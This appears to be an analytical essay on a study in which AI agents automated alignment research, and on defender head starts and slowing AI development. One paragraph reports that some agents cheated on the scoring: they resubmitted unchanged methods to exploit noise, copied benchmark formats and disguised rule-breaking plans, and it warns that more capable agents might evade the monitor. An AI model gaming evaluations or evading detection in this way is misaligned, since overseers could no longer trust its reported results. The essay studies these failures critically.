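In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether AI models could speed up alignment research as much as they were speeding up the development of their successors. It also announced a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August study covers ten problems.

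Each problem is a known way for a model to misbehave, such as deceiving users, following instructions hidden in a document, revealing private information or claiming more certainty than it should. Five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results before trying again.

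A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. If a model starts at 60% and reaches 90%, the method has closed three-quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

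Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the leading method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

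Chen and his co-authors also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

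The comparison favors the agents. They could learn from their failures, while the researchers submitted one idea and never saw how it performed. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. It also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which suggests this proposal closed roughly 60% to 70%. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. If random error typically moves a score by three points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about eight points better than it is. Chen and his co-authors acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

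Some agents tried to exploit the same noise in the scores. Another AI model flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and more capable agents might.

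Chen and his co-authors also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% in simulated conversations covering all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 could pick its best attempt using the same kind of test that measured its success. The two models were also close in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether people could use today's models to align far more capable ones.

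An earlier version of the paper had a stronger title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title is better because the method works only on failures that researchers can already measure, which excludes those too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Nobody knows whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Failures that no one measures may be the most dangerous. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI sabotages it. Much of this research involves vague questions and answers that are hard to check, so people and AI systems may miss the same errors and wrongly conclude that the next system is safe. Adding more AI reviewers won't help much if they share the same blind spots. Finding no solution would be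 safer than false confidence, because people would know they had failed.

The study shows that automation can speed up some safety research, but it would have to speed up safety research more than capability research to change the order of developments. The agents' method would also suit many capability problems, with different benchmarks. Chen and his co-authors worry that alignment may improve more slowly, because the hardest failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, while feedback on capability is easier to get. A fairer test of the principle would give the same agents equal budgets for both kinds of research and compare how quickly each improves.

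### A head start for defenders

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave selected defenders early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. Such models can find software flaws for criminals to exploit or for engineers to repair, and early access lets the engineers start sooner.

Giving defenders a head start with a model changes relative timing, but it succeeds only if they can repair the flaws and install the repairs before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose this takes 60 days. If attackers have to wait 90 days, defenders finish a month early. If a rival company releases a similar model after 30 days, the software is exposed for a month, compared with two months without the head start.

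Organisations also differ widely from the average. A big technology company may install a repair overnight, while a small hospital may take a year. Publishing a repair can even help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw in the old version. A developer can improve the outcome by giving the people who maintain widely used software access to its model and by helping slower organisations update. It also has to keep the model from being stolen, or defenders lose their head start.

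Whether early access reduces risk depends on the alternative. It is clearly safer than giving everyone the model on the same day. But as with making a virus to develop a vaccine, it may not be safer than never building the model, unless someone else would soon have built one anyway.

Over a longer period, the same models could make software much harder to attack. Carlsmith suggests that if AI systems could prove enough code secure, they might radically improve the world's cybersecurity. Defenders would then keep their advantage even after attackers had similar technology.

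### Slowing the frontier

Others want to slow automated AI development itself. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, called for this, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar case in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally.

Whether this would be differential progress depends on what slows down. In the earlier example, the capability frontier started at 10 and rose by 10% a month, while the safety range started at 12 and rose by 5%.

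| | Monthly growth of the frontier | Monthly growth of the safety range | Frontier overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10% | 5% | 3.9 months |
| Both at half speed | 5% | 2.5% | 7.6 months |
| Only the frontier at half speed | 5% | 5% | Never |

If safety and capability research slow down equally, the most advanced models still outgrow the available safety methods at about the same level of capability, only later. The extra time helps with work that doesn't depend on the pace of AI research, such as negotiating a treaty or repairing old software, but it doesn't help safety research catch up. If only capability research slows down, the models stay within the range that safety methods can handle. The principle therefore most clearly supports a slowdown in which companies keep using their best models for safety research but hold back work on making the next models more capable.

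Amodei's outside evaluators would help people see when the frontier is getting close to the limit. This is a protective development even if the pace never changes, and the evaluators would not change it by themselves. Coordinating the industry's pace could fall under either of the last two rows in the table, depending on what the companies agree to slow.

The main argument against a slowdown is that other developers may not join it. Forethought points out that if some investors or companies hold back, others may replace them. If only the most careful companies slow down, the least careful may take the lead. Delay also harms people who are ill now, which matters most to those who count only the interests of people already alive.

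A slowdown needs careful design because companies that stop training more capable models but keep buying chips can make a much larger jump when it ends. An agreement that also limits computing power would avoid this, but it would have to leave enough for safety research.

People also disagree about when to slow down. If society will tolerate only a limited delay, Carlsmith thinks there is a case for saving it for the period when AI systems can do the most safety work. But he adds that restraint may become easier with practice, and that people have good reason to doubt a company that races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment. Embedding evaluators and agreeing on how to measure the pace of development would be useful preparation whichever view is right, because both take time to set up.

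A rule that slows only capability research also requires someone to decide which research counts as capability research. Ren and his co-authors observed that companies already have reasons to present capability work as safety work, because it improves their image. A limit on capability research would give them a much stronger reason. Inspectors would have to check what companies train and tell their automated researchers to improve, and how much computing power they give each kind of work.
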